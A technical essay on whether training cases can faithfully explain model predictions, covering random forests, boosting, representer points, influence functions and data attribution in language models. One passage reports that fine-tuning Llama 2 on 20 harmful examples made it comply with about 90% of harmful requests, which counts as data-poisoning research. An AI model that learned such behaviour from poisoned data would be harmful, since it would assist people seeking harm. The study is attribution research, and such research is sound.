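| C | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The weighted sum is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 22.5. For a forest of T trees,

w_i(q) = (1/T) · Σ n_it / n_t

where n_t is the number of training cases in the leaf that the query reaches in tree t, and n_it is how often case i occurs among them. A case can occur more than once, or not at all, because each tree usually trains on a random sample drawn with replacement.

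Weights can reproduce one prediction and still be wrong. For example, weights of 7/12 on A and 5/12 on C also give 22.5. But if B had sold for 24 and the trees had kept the same leaves, the forest would have predicted 24.5. The weights in the table would also give 24.5, while the alternative weights would still give 22.5. Only one set of weights reproduces the forest's predictions in general, according to *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024), which describes a forest as a nearest-neighbour rule whose weights adapt to the query.

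The same weights work for yes-or-no outcomes. If the bank records a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the total weight on borrowers who defaulted is the forest's predicted probability of default, provided the forest averages the trees' probabilities. Some forests count one vote per tree instead, which can give a different result. If the applicant reaches three leaves in which 60%, 60% and 0% of borrowers defaulted, two of the three trees vote for default, but the average probability is 40%. The two methods always agree when every leaf contains a single outcome.

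Researchers used forests to measure similarity long before they had exact weights. Leo Breiman defined the proximity of two cases as the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. This measure ignores how many other cases are in the leaf. Suppose a forest has two trees, and the query reaches a leaf with one house that sold for 10 in the first tree and a leaf with three houses that each sold for 40 in the second. The forest predicts 25, the average of the two leaf means. Breiman's measure gives all four houses the same proximity to the query, so weighting their prices by proximity gives 32.5.

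Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, identify another problem with comparisons between training cases. Trees often grow until each leaf contains only one class, so a tree puts any two of its training cases with different outcomes in different leaves. Breiman's proximities therefore make the classes look better separated than they are. On a set of sonar recordings, the forest misclassified 16.9% of cases that its trees had not trained on, but a vote weighted by Breiman's proximities misclassified only about 2% of the training cases.

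Rhodes and colleagues' version divides by the number of training cases in the leaf and, for a stored case, uses only the trees that did not train on it. They prove that the weighted vote then equals the forest's prediction from those trees. For a new query, every tree counts, because none has trained on it. On 18 of 19 data sets, the weighted vote had exactly the same error rate on test cases as the forest, and Rhodes and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random tie-breaking. The vote using Breiman's proximities matched the forest's error rate on only four data sets, and differed from it by 11.5 percentage points on heart disease.

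### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting, the method behind the widely used XGBoost software, also combines trees, but it trains them in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Geertsema and Lu prove that exact weights still exist when the model predicts a quantity and is trained on squared error, though some of the weights can be negative.

Take houses A, B and C again, in order of floor area, and a query slightly larger than C. The model starts from the average price, 23.3. The first tree separates C from the other two and corrects the predictions to 15 for A and B and 40 for C. That leaves errors of −5 for A, +5 for B and 0 for C. The second tree separates A from the other two and adds 2.5, the average remaining error of B and C, to any house in their leaf. The query lands with C both times, so its prediction is 42.5. In terms of the recorded prices,

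42.5 = −0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 1 × 40

House A never shares a leaf with the query but has a negative weight. If A had sold for more, the first tree would have predicted a higher price for B, and the second tree would then have added less to the query's prediction. The prediction is also higher than any recorded price, which is impossible for an average with positive weights. Real systems add only a fraction of each correction, often a tenth, but the weights arise in the same way. The weighted prices reproduce the prediction exactly, but it is hard to present a house to a buyer as a precedent when a higher sale price for that house would have lowered the prediction.

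Some boosted models do not have these weights. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss starts from log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the overall default rate p, which is not a weighted sum of outcomes. Geertsema and Lu show that later trees could restore exactness only if they cancelled this term perfectly. A bank that predicts default with standard boosting software is therefore unlikely to get an exact example attribution, although it could get one with a random forest.

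### Representer points in neural networks

Geertsema and Lu also prove that no fixed weights on recorded outcomes can reproduce the predictions of an ordinary neural network trained end to end. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives a different kind of exact decomposition, which divides the network's score among the training cases and follows from the way the last layer is trained.

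Let f_i be the representation of case i just before the last layer, and θ the last layer's weights, so that the score is s_i = θ · f_i. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights. When training has converged, a small change in θ makes no difference to this total, which means that

(1/n) · Σ (∂L_i/∂s_i) · f_i + 2λθ = 0

where L_i is the loss on case i and n the number of cases. Solving for θ gives θ = Σ α_i f_i, with α_i = −(1/(2λn)) · ∂L_i/∂s_i. The query's score is therefore

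s(q) = Σ α_i · (f_i · f_q)

Each term is the contribution of one training case. The contribution is large if the case's representation is similar to the query's and its multiplier α_i is large.

For a yes-or-no prediction with the usual loss, α_i equals (y_i − p_i) / (2λn), where p_i is the network's predicted probability for case i. The multiplier is therefore the network's error on that case, scaled by a constant. If the network gives default probabilities of 0.80 to borrower D, 0.95 to C and 0.58 to A, the multipliers are in the ratio 0.20 to 0.05 to −0.58. Borrower A, whom the network misclassified, has the multiplier that is largest in magnitude. The method can therefore favour cases that the network predicted poorly over those most similar to the query. Each multiplier already depends on the recorded outcome, so the contributions are not weights on outcomes, and the method does not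 conflict with the impossibility proof.

A negative contribution means that a case lowers the score for the class in question. Yeh and colleagues used negative contributions to investigate a network that labels animals. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. Each showed antelopes beside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labeled only as the other animal. The network had learned to lower the antelope score for such scenes. A search for the nearest cases with the predicted label would have returned images of deer and would not have revealed this problem.

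The decomposition is exact only if training included the penalty and converged. It applies to the score, not to the probability that the network computes from it. If an existing network does not meet these conditions, Yeh and colleagues retrain its last layer with the penalty to imitate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the original and reconstructed outputs was almost 1, but the reconstruction was no longer exact. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, adds that the method relies entirely on the representation before the last layer, so it cannot attribute anything that happens earlier. The survey also suggests that the method could count as part of the model's design, since the last layer has to be trained in a particular way.

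### What a short list leaves out

An exact attribution is of little use to a loan officer if it contains thousands of cases. Shortening it means keeping the cases with the largest weights and rescaling those weights to add up to 1. In the two-tree forest, keeping only house B gives 20 instead of 22.5. Adding a second house makes the estimate worse, since A and B together give 16.7, and B and C give 26.7.

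If the cases shown have a total weight of W, the error from leaving out the rest is

f(q) − shown = (1 − W) · (rest − shown)

where "shown" and "rest" are the weighted averages of the two groups. For house B, that is 0.5 × (25 − 20) = 2.5. With positive weights and a 50% threshold, a yes-or-no decision is certain once the cases shown with one outcome hold more than half of all the weight. Until then, the cases left out could reverse it.

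Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, counted how many cases have any weight in a prediction, using measurements of how 4,200 chemical compounds divide between water and an oily solvent. Forests of 100 trees gave weight to about 54 cases per query when predicting the measured value. They gave weight to about 566 when predicting only whether the value was above average, because the trees stopped splitting earlier and left more cases in each leaf. With 1,500 trees, the numbers rose to about 320 and 2,050, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

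He then kept only the cases with the largest weights, in forests of 500 trees. The second task in the table is recognising MNIST's handwritten digits:

| Cases kept | Compounds: share of weight | Compounds: typical error | Digits: share of weight | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.988 | 0.8% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.822 | 2.9% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 59% | 0.803 | 4.8% | 97.4% |
| 20 | 69% | 0.793 | 7.7% | 98.2% |
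| 50 | 82% | 0.788 | 14.0% | 98.4% |
| All | 100% | 0.796 | 100% | 97.2% |

"All" means an average of 138 compounds or 5,847 digits. Ten digits carrying less than 5% of the weight predict slightly better than the whole forest. But these figures measure accuracy against the true labels, not how often the shortened list agrees with the forest. At 50 cases, the error rates imply that the two disagree on between 1.2% and 4.4% of digits. Boström avoids this problem by using the shortened list as the predictor. The few cases shown then explain that predictor's output exactly, but not the original forest's output.

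Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, did measure agreement. They replaced the final step of a neural network with a weighted vote over all the training cases, in which a case's weight falls off exponentially with the squared distance between its representation and the query's. They then checked how often the nearest few cases gave the same decision as the full vote:

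| Data set | Classes | 1 case | 10 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lending Club loans | 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Census income | 2 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Programming questions | 20 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
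| Amazon reviews | 5 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Forest cover type | 7 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

For the loans, ten cases nearly always reproduce the model's decision. For forest cover, even 100 cases give a different decision for about one query in six. Card and colleagues also report that most queries need a substantial proportion of the training data before the remaining cases can no longer change the decision. A short list therefore often gives the model's decision but does not guarantee it. Stating the total weight of the cases shown would let a user see how much weight is missing.

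### Is case-based explanation sound for other models?

Dodge accepts neighbours as a sound explanation only for nearest-neighbour models or similar ones. By "sound" he means that the explanation contains nothing false about the model, even if it leaves things out. He adds that sound uses are rare. A 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, did not list k-nearest neighbours, so at most the 3.3% of respondents who chose "other" could have meant it.

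In the same survey, the figure for decision trees and random forests is 74.1%. A forest's prediction is a weighted average over cases, so forests are "similar" in the relevant sense, and the sound uses are far more common than Dodge suggests. Dodge also objects that a given distance can be harmless in one region and change the decision in another. This objection doesn't apply to forest weights, which adapt to the region because they depend on which leaves the query reaches. However, a list of the plain nearest neighbours would still misdescribe the forest. The explanation has to list the cases that share leaves with the query, along with their weights.

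For models without exact weights, the best reply to Dodge's objection is that neighbours can serve as a surrogate, which doesn't imply that the model itself compares cases. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes neighbours in this way. LIME's linear formula is also a surrogate, and few of the models it explains compute a linear formula, so requiring an explanation to copy the model's mechanism would rule out LIME too. A surrogate only has to match the model's behaviour, which researchers can test for any model, for example with the consistency and sufficiency measures of Dasgupta and colleagues.

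The reply works only if the explanation is worded just as modestly. The insurance explanation about Claire begins, "This decision was based on thousands of similar cases," which is a claim about how the model reached the decision and is false for most models. "The model made the same decision for these three customers" is more modest, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The reply also does not answer all of his criticism, because a few neighbours with the same decision still do not show where the decision would change.

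Even when the weights on training cases reproduce a prediction exactly, it is difficult to explain why the model gave the cases those weights, as Card and colleagues acknowledge about their classifier. A forest's weights, for example, show that case B counted twice as much as case A, but not which tests put B in both leaves.

### Replacing the original model

If stored cases reproduce a model's decisions, the bank could use them instead of the model. The usual reason to keep a model whose decisions they don't reproduce is that it is more accurate. But two predictors can differ in accuracy only because of queries on which they disagree. If the model is right on 90% of queries and the neighbours on 85%, they must disagree on at least 5% of queries. The model's entire advantage therefore comes from queries on which the neighbours point to a different decision and so fail to explain the model's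 decision.

Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, set out to build a twin system and concluded that they did not need one. They had trained XGBoost on 5.9 million records to predict flight take-off delays. The twin averaged the delays of the three nearest stored records, weighting each feature by its importance in XGBoost. Its average error was lower than XGBoost's. On the 67,495 test records predicted most accurately, the errors were 0.52 minutes for the twin and 2.72 for XGBoost.

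The comparison was not equal, however. The researchers trained XGBoost on flights from May to August and tested it on the first days of September and October, but they scored the twin by predicting each record from the others. The twin's neighbours could include flights from the same day, with the same weather and congestion, and perhaps another record of the same flight. A fair test would give the twin only records from before September. Still, the result shows why a team should test the twin as a predictor by itself before assuming that it needs the black box.

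The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued for models designed to be understandable, instead of black boxes explained afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, includes case-based reasoning among such models. The paper covers both nearest neighbours and prototypes, which are a small set of representative cases that the model compares with every query.

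Card and colleagues' results support her position. On eight of their nine data sets, the weighted vote's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of a standard network's. On the ninth, forest cover, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Training took about 50% longer per pass through the data. EBE-DNN and Boström's shortened forests also replace the original predictor with one whose cases explain it exactly.

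Replacing the model is not always possible. A bank that rents its model from a supplier cannot rebuild it. An applicant refused last year needs an explanation of the model that refused her, even if the bank has since switched to a better one. Cases may also be confidential, which Dodge considers a drawback of the whole approach. When they are, Card and colleagues suggest showing only the weights and outcomes, which still shows how unusual the query is.

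### Explaining a nearest-neighbour rule

Even when the model is a plain nearest-neighbour rule, the neighbours may not explain much. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s by the single nearest stored image. It correctly labels one image a 4 because the nearest stored image is a 4. That is the complete and exact reason, but each image has 784 pixels, and the neighbour does not show which of them mattered. Changing 13 pixels would have made the nearest stored image a 9. Those pixels mark the part of the digit's shape that separates the two classes in this case.

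They also study abductive explanations, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Suppose a case base has three yes-or-no features and one case for each of the eight combinations. The outcome is positive exactly when the third feature is "yes" and at least one of the other two is "yes". For a query with three "no" answers, the third answer alone guarantees a negative decision. The first two together also guarantee it, but neither does alone. The nearest case is identical to the query, so it doesn't show which answers guarantee the decision.

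Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case base as the number of features grows. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is also NP-hard if distance is the sum of the absolute differences, but an efficient algorithm exists for straight-line distance with a fixed number of neighbours. In experiments with a single neighbour, general-purpose solvers still produced explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases.

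## Does the explanation depend on the model, and the model on the cases shown?

Suppose the bank replaced its model with one with random weights. If the loan officer still saw borrowers A, B and C beside the applicant's file, those borrowers could not have been evidence about the original model. Now suppose the bank had trained the original model without A, B and C. If that model would still have predicted default, their records did not lead to the prediction. A set of neighbours can pass either check and fail the other.

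### Scrambling the weights

The model randomization test compares the explanations for a trained model with those for the same model with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for heat maps that highlight important pixels. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, applied it to stored cases. For each query, they ranked every training case by its relevance under the trained model and again under the random one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

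Any distance between input values fails this test, because nothing in its formula comes from the model. The plain distance ranks A, B and C first whichever model the bank uses. A distance with an analyst's hand-chosen feature weights may rank other borrowers first, but its ranking doesn't depend on the model either.

Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures of relevance on two image, two text and two tabular data sets, using logistic regression and neural networks. Nine measures compare lists of numbers by straight-line distance, cosine or dot product. The lists are the input values, the representation in the last hidden layer, or the representations in all hidden layers joined. The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the products, so it grows with the size of the numbers. The other five measures compare gradients, which describe how each case would change the model's weights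 during training.

All five gradient-based measures passed, as did straight-line distance and cosine in the last hidden layer. The three input measures failed with a correlation of exactly 1. The measures on the joined layers also failed, with correlations of about 0.8 on MNIST, probably because a network with random weights still tends to give similar inputs similar representations.

The threshold for passing was lenient. On one of the tabular data sets, the last-layer measures had correlations of 0.62 and 0.60, so scrambling the weights left much of the ranking unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the correlations for the same measures stayed below 0.1.

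High agreement with a model's predictions is not enough to show that the neighbours depend on the model. For 93% of MNIST queries, the training image with the closest pixels had the label that the trained network predicted, although pixel distance does not depend on the network. Pixel distance and the network are both good at recognising digits, so they usually give the same answer.

### Matching the class and the subclass

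Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of their own. The identical class test checks whether the most relevant training case has the class that the model predicts for the query, which is the same as agreement with a single neighbour. For the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained the model to tell only the groups apart. If cats and frogs both end up in group A, for example, a measure succeeds on a photograph of a cat only if it selects another cat.

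They present these as tests of plausibility (whether an explanation convinces the user), not faithfulness. An explanation that an image shows a cat because a similar image showed a dog looks broken, and people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But the dog image may be the one the network treats most like the query, in which case the explanation is faithful but implausible.

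The subclass test can penalise faithful explanations. If cats and frogs are both in group A, a network can learn to separate group A from group B without distinguishing cats from frogs. If it treats them alike, a frog is a faithful explanation for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the networks' representations to check for this. The original classes formed fairly clear clusters on MNIST but only vague ones on CIFAR-10, so low subclass scores on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the networks rather than the explanations.

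These are the average scores over all data sets and models:

| Measure | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, straight line | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Input, cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Input, dot product | failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Last layer, straight line | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last layer, dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
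| All layers, straight line | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| All layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| All layers, dot product | failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

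Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests, although it did not always score highest. For one network on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.54 on the subclass test, while the cosine over all layers scored 0.71.

### Why the gradient cosine does well

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient g(x) of the loss on case x lists how much that loss would change with a small change in each weight. The gradient cosine measures whether two cases push the weights in the same direction:

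R(q, x) = g(q)·g(x) / (‖g(q)‖ · ‖g(x)‖)

The query has no recorded outcome yet, so its gradient uses the model's prediction as the label.

Suppose the bank's model is a logistic regression without a constant term. The gradient for a borrower with features x is (p − y)·x, where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. So p − y is negative for borrowers who defaulted and positive for those who repaid. The applicant is treated as a default because the model predicts one. The gradient cosine is therefore the ordinary cosine between the applicant's features and the borrower's, with its sign reversed if the borrower repaid. It is 0.98 for D, 0.97 for C, −0.94 for E, −0.98 for B and −1.00 for A. Borrower A's features are the most similar to the applicant's, but A ranks last because A repaid.

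With more than two classes, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine of such a model is

R(q, x) = cos(r(q), r(x)) · cos(q, x)

where r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the case's own class. The first factor can't be negative when the two classes match, but it can be when they differ. They found the same pattern in a neural network.

The near-perfect score of 0.996 is therefore partly built in, like the agreement of COLE on images. In the two-class example, the model's weights affect the ranking only through its prediction for the query. A random model would leave the ranking unchanged if it also predicted default, and would exactly reverse it if it predicted repayment. Over many queries, these correlations of 1 and −1 could average to zero, so the measure would pass the randomization test. The experiment's data sets had at least four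 classes, so its results are not this extreme. The subclass score is better evidence because the first factor alone did about as well as chance there, so the rest of the gradient must account for the average of 0.753.

The gradient dot product does worse because it also grows with the size of the gradients, so like representer points it can favour cases that the model predicted badly. A borrower who defaulted although the model gave a 2% probability of default would have a factor p − y of −0.98, about 20 times the −0.05 for C, and would head the list for almost every applicant with a predicted default. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few unusual images with very large gradients ranked highest for many queries, whatever their class. Dividing by the length of the gradients, as the cosine does, removes the problem.

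### Influence functions

An unusual case that comes first in every list is a poor precedent, but it may be one of the cases that changed the model most. The direct way to check is to remove the case from the training data, retrain the model and measure how the loss on the query changes. Doing this for each of 50,000 cases means training 50,000 models.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They treat the removal of a case as a small reduction in its weight, calculate how the model's best weights would shift, and multiply the shift by the query's gradient:

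change in loss on q if x is removed ≈ (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

n is the number of training cases. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, and so how strongly the other cases hold the weights in place. A positive result means removing x would raise the loss, so x supported the prediction. Leaving out H and the constant gives the gradient dot product, and dividing that by the lengths of the gradients gives the gradient cosine.

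The estimate assumes that training has converged and that the loss has a single lowest point, which is generally untrue of deep networks. Poché and colleagues describe a resulting dispute, in which one group found the estimates fragile for deep networks and another replied that they approximate something other than full retraining and should be judged against that.

Even if influence and similarity were both measured perfectly, they would often select different cases. If D were one of fifty almost identical borrowers in the bank's records, removing D would barely change the model, because it would learn the same thing from the other forty-nine. A case can also influence a prediction without resembling the query, as house A did in the boosted trees. The low scores of influence functions on the class tests therefore show that they are poor at finding similar cases, but don't measure how well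 they find influential ones.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested the influence of neighbours directly. They took 500 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found the nearest training images in the network's last layer. For each test image, they removed its neighbours from the training data, trained a new network from scratch, and checked whether the prediction had changed. They repeated this with different numbers of neighbours. For comparison, they did the same with the cases that influence functions ranked highest, using 100 test images:

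| Predictions changed after removing | 1 case | 5 cases | 10 cases | 15 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, MNIST | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Influential cases, MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neighbours, CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| Influential cases, CIFAR-10 | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

On MNIST, predictions changed for three to five of the 500 images. On CIFAR-10, about one prediction in five changed, but removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one. With 500 images, chance alone moves a figure near 20% by about two points, which is enough to explain most of the variation along the row.

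It would be remarkable if removing one image out of 50,000 reversed a fifth of all predictions, and the experiment has no control to rule out that retraining the network changes many predictions even when the data stay the same. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. Two networks of the same design, trained on identical data, disagreed on about 8% of test images. Starting both from the same initial weights reduced this to just under 6%. When the order of the training data was also the same, the disagreement disappeared on ordinary processors, but it was still 3.7% on graphics processors because their calculations are not exactly repeatable.

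The 8% can't simply be subtracted from the 20%, because the networks were different. Two networks can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so the error rates of Yadav and Chaudhuri's original and retrained networks must add up to about 20% or more. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, the two error rates added up to about 17%. They also found that networks disagree more often on images that a network gets wrong, so retraining alone may have changed more than 8% of predictions in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment.

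The losses also suggest that the neighbours contributed little to this result. If the neighbours had supported the predictions, removing them should have raised the loss on the test image. On CIFAR-10 the loss fell for about 70% of images, and it fell on average for every number of neighbours removed. The retrained networks may simply have been better than the original. Yadav and Chaudhuri attribute the similar results for neighbours and influence functions to having searched for influential cases among only 1,000 training images to save computing time. But the results would also be similar if both tests mostly measured the effect of retraining.

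A better design would train several networks without the neighbours, several without the same number of randomly chosen cases, and several on all the data. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), which studies a different kind of explanation, includes part of this comparison. It used 100 models that each lacked one training point and 100 that differed only in their random initial weights. The problem also occurs with data other than images. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), ordinary training on different samples of one scientific data set changed between 10% and 12% of predictions.

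### Similarity and influence in language models

Comparing representations takes far less computation than estimating influence, so whether similar training texts are also the influential ones has become a practical question for language models. The answer depends heavily on the test used.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared three gradient-based estimates of influence with the similarity of representations in two models of about seven billion parameters. In one task, which was to identify the emotion in a sentence, the training example with the most similar representation in Llama 2 matched the test sentence's emotion 88.5% of the time. The example chosen by the best influence estimate matched 33.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions work poorly on language models. But their test, much like Hanawa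 and colleagues' identical class test, assumes that the most influential examples belong to the same class as the query, which favours similarity.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring influence. They trained the models on a mixture of 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. Llama 2 then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 1% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group had clearly caused the behaviour. Ranking the training examples by similarity of representations put a harmful one first for 97.7% of harmful requests, compared with 7.3% for the best influence estimate.

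Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, reached nearly the opposite result with the same measure of similarity. They taught a language model invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so the documents stating a fact were the only place the model could have learned it. In some versions they added irrelevant documents worded like the test question. They then counted what share of the true source documents each method placed at the top of its list:

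| Method | Made-up functions | With look-alike documents | Invented sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Similar representations | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Influence functions | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Influence functions, revised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Similarity of representations ranked the look-alikes above the true sources in almost every comparison. The best method was BM25, which measures word overlap and gives rare words more weight. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) had already used it as a baseline. BM25 ignores the model, so it would fail the randomization test with a correlation of 1, yet here it found almost all the documents from which the model had learned the answer. Yu and colleagues point out that it could do so because each fact contained distinctive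 words. Their review of earlier benchmarks includes some on which gradient methods did better than BM25.

The revision in the last row corrects two weaknesses of influence functions. First, the gradient for a word shrinks towards zero as the model learns to predict that word confidently, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute little to a document's score. Second, averaging over the whole text obscures the word fragments that score highest. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove the first effect, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring fragments to avoid the second. They also tested influence on a separate collection of facts by removing documents and retraining the model, averaging the results over eight runs. Removing the documents ranked highest by the standard influence function reduced accuracy by 30%, while removing those ranked highest by the revised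 version reduced it by 46%.

The gradient cosine, which Hanawa and colleagues recommended for classifiers, has a further problem in language models, where it can depend more on a question's format than on its subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data. After a correction for noise, the cosine was about 0.4 between gradients for different subjects in the same kind of format, and about 0 between gradients for the same questions in different kinds of format. A true-or-false question about trivia therefore counts as more similar to a true-or-false question about arithmetic than to the same trivia question with four options. The measure may still be right about influence, since examples in the same format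 often improve a model's results. But a user shown the arithmetic question as an explanation would probably not understand why it was chosen.

One kind of method also cannot safely replace another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only methods of the same type, such as two based on gradients, consistently predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy. Between types, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap and general-purpose text embeddings, neither of which uses the model being explained. Similarly, no method was best at every task in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection,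 toxicity filtering and fact tracing.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) tries to make similarity reflect influence by training a small text-embedding model using 10,000 different subsets of training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that retrieves training texts with similar representations, but states that these are not a claim about causes. A bank could likewise tell the applicant that its model represents her much as it represents three borrowers who defaulted. To tell her that those defaults led to the refusal, the bank would have to train the model repeatedly with and without those cases.

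## What happens when the nearest cases are far away or all alike?

A neighbour search returns k cases for every query, even if the bank has never lent to anyone similar. Suppose someone who earns 90 and owes 20 applies for a loan. Under the plain distance, the three nearest of the five borrowers are E, B and A, at 44.6, 44.7 and 46.1, whereas the original applicant's nearest borrower was only 5 away. All three repaid, so the vote is unanimous, but the model predicts default because the debt is above 16.

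Close cases can be uninformative too. If an applicant owes 60 and so does everyone nearby, the model predicts default for all of them. The neighbours then all match the model's prediction but don't show that its decision changes at a debt of 16.

### Sparse regions and many features

Some applicants have no close stored cases because few people like them have ever applied. Poché and colleagues warn that the retrieved cases may then be too far away to be relevant. Even a large case base may not help, because the number of cases needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose the features are independent and evenly spread, and a stored borrower counts as close if each feature differs from the applicant's by at most a tenth of that feature's range. With one feature, about one borrower in five is close. With two features, about one in 25 is close, and with ten, about one in 10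 million.

Having many features also makes distances more alike. Take two random records whose features are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The squared difference in one feature has an average of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms, where d is the number of features, so its standard deviation relative to its average is

√(7d/180) / (d/6) ≈ 1.18 / √d

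| Features | Relative spread of squared distance | Distance to the nearest of 1,000 cases, relative to the average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | about 3% |
| 100 | 12% | about 80% |
| 1,000 | 4% | about 94% |

With 1,000 features, the nearest case is hardly closer than a randomly chosen one, and a small change in the feature weights can change which case is nearest.

Real data are usually less extreme because features depend on each other. For instance, neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit tend to have similar values. This helps to explain why pixel distance did well on digits in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. Taking the feature weights from the model also helps. But neither helps an applicant who is unusual in the features the model uses. In that situation, the system should at least show how far away the cases are. If the Lipschitz constant is known, the margin condition gives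 a distance beyond which a case guarantees nothing about the query.

### Checking explanations from a sample

Outsiders need a lot of data to check explanations that each cover only a small region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who doesn't trust the company that supplies the explanations. For instance, an employer might make its hiring software look fairer than it is. The auditor gets a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but cannot submit inputs of her own.

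Each explanation consists of a region around one person and a simple rule that should match the model inside it. One example is "Everyone within this distance of borrower D gets the same decision as D." The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong, or 1 minus the region agreement.

The auditor wants to know how many explanations have a local loss above some tolerance. To estimate the loss for one region, she needs other people from her sample who fall inside it. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, only about nλ people in a sample of n will fall inside it.

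Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample must grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With a much smaller sample, any auditing method will, for some model and set of explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about 1/λ times a factor that depends on the required accuracy. If each region contains one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has about one person per region. Estimating a local loss of 10% with a standard error of three percentage points requires about 100 people in the region, or a million applicants in all.

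The company can't simply use larger regions, because a simple rule may not fit them. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For any explanation that applies a linear rule to a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one person in 20,000 with 10 features, and less than one in a billion with 20.

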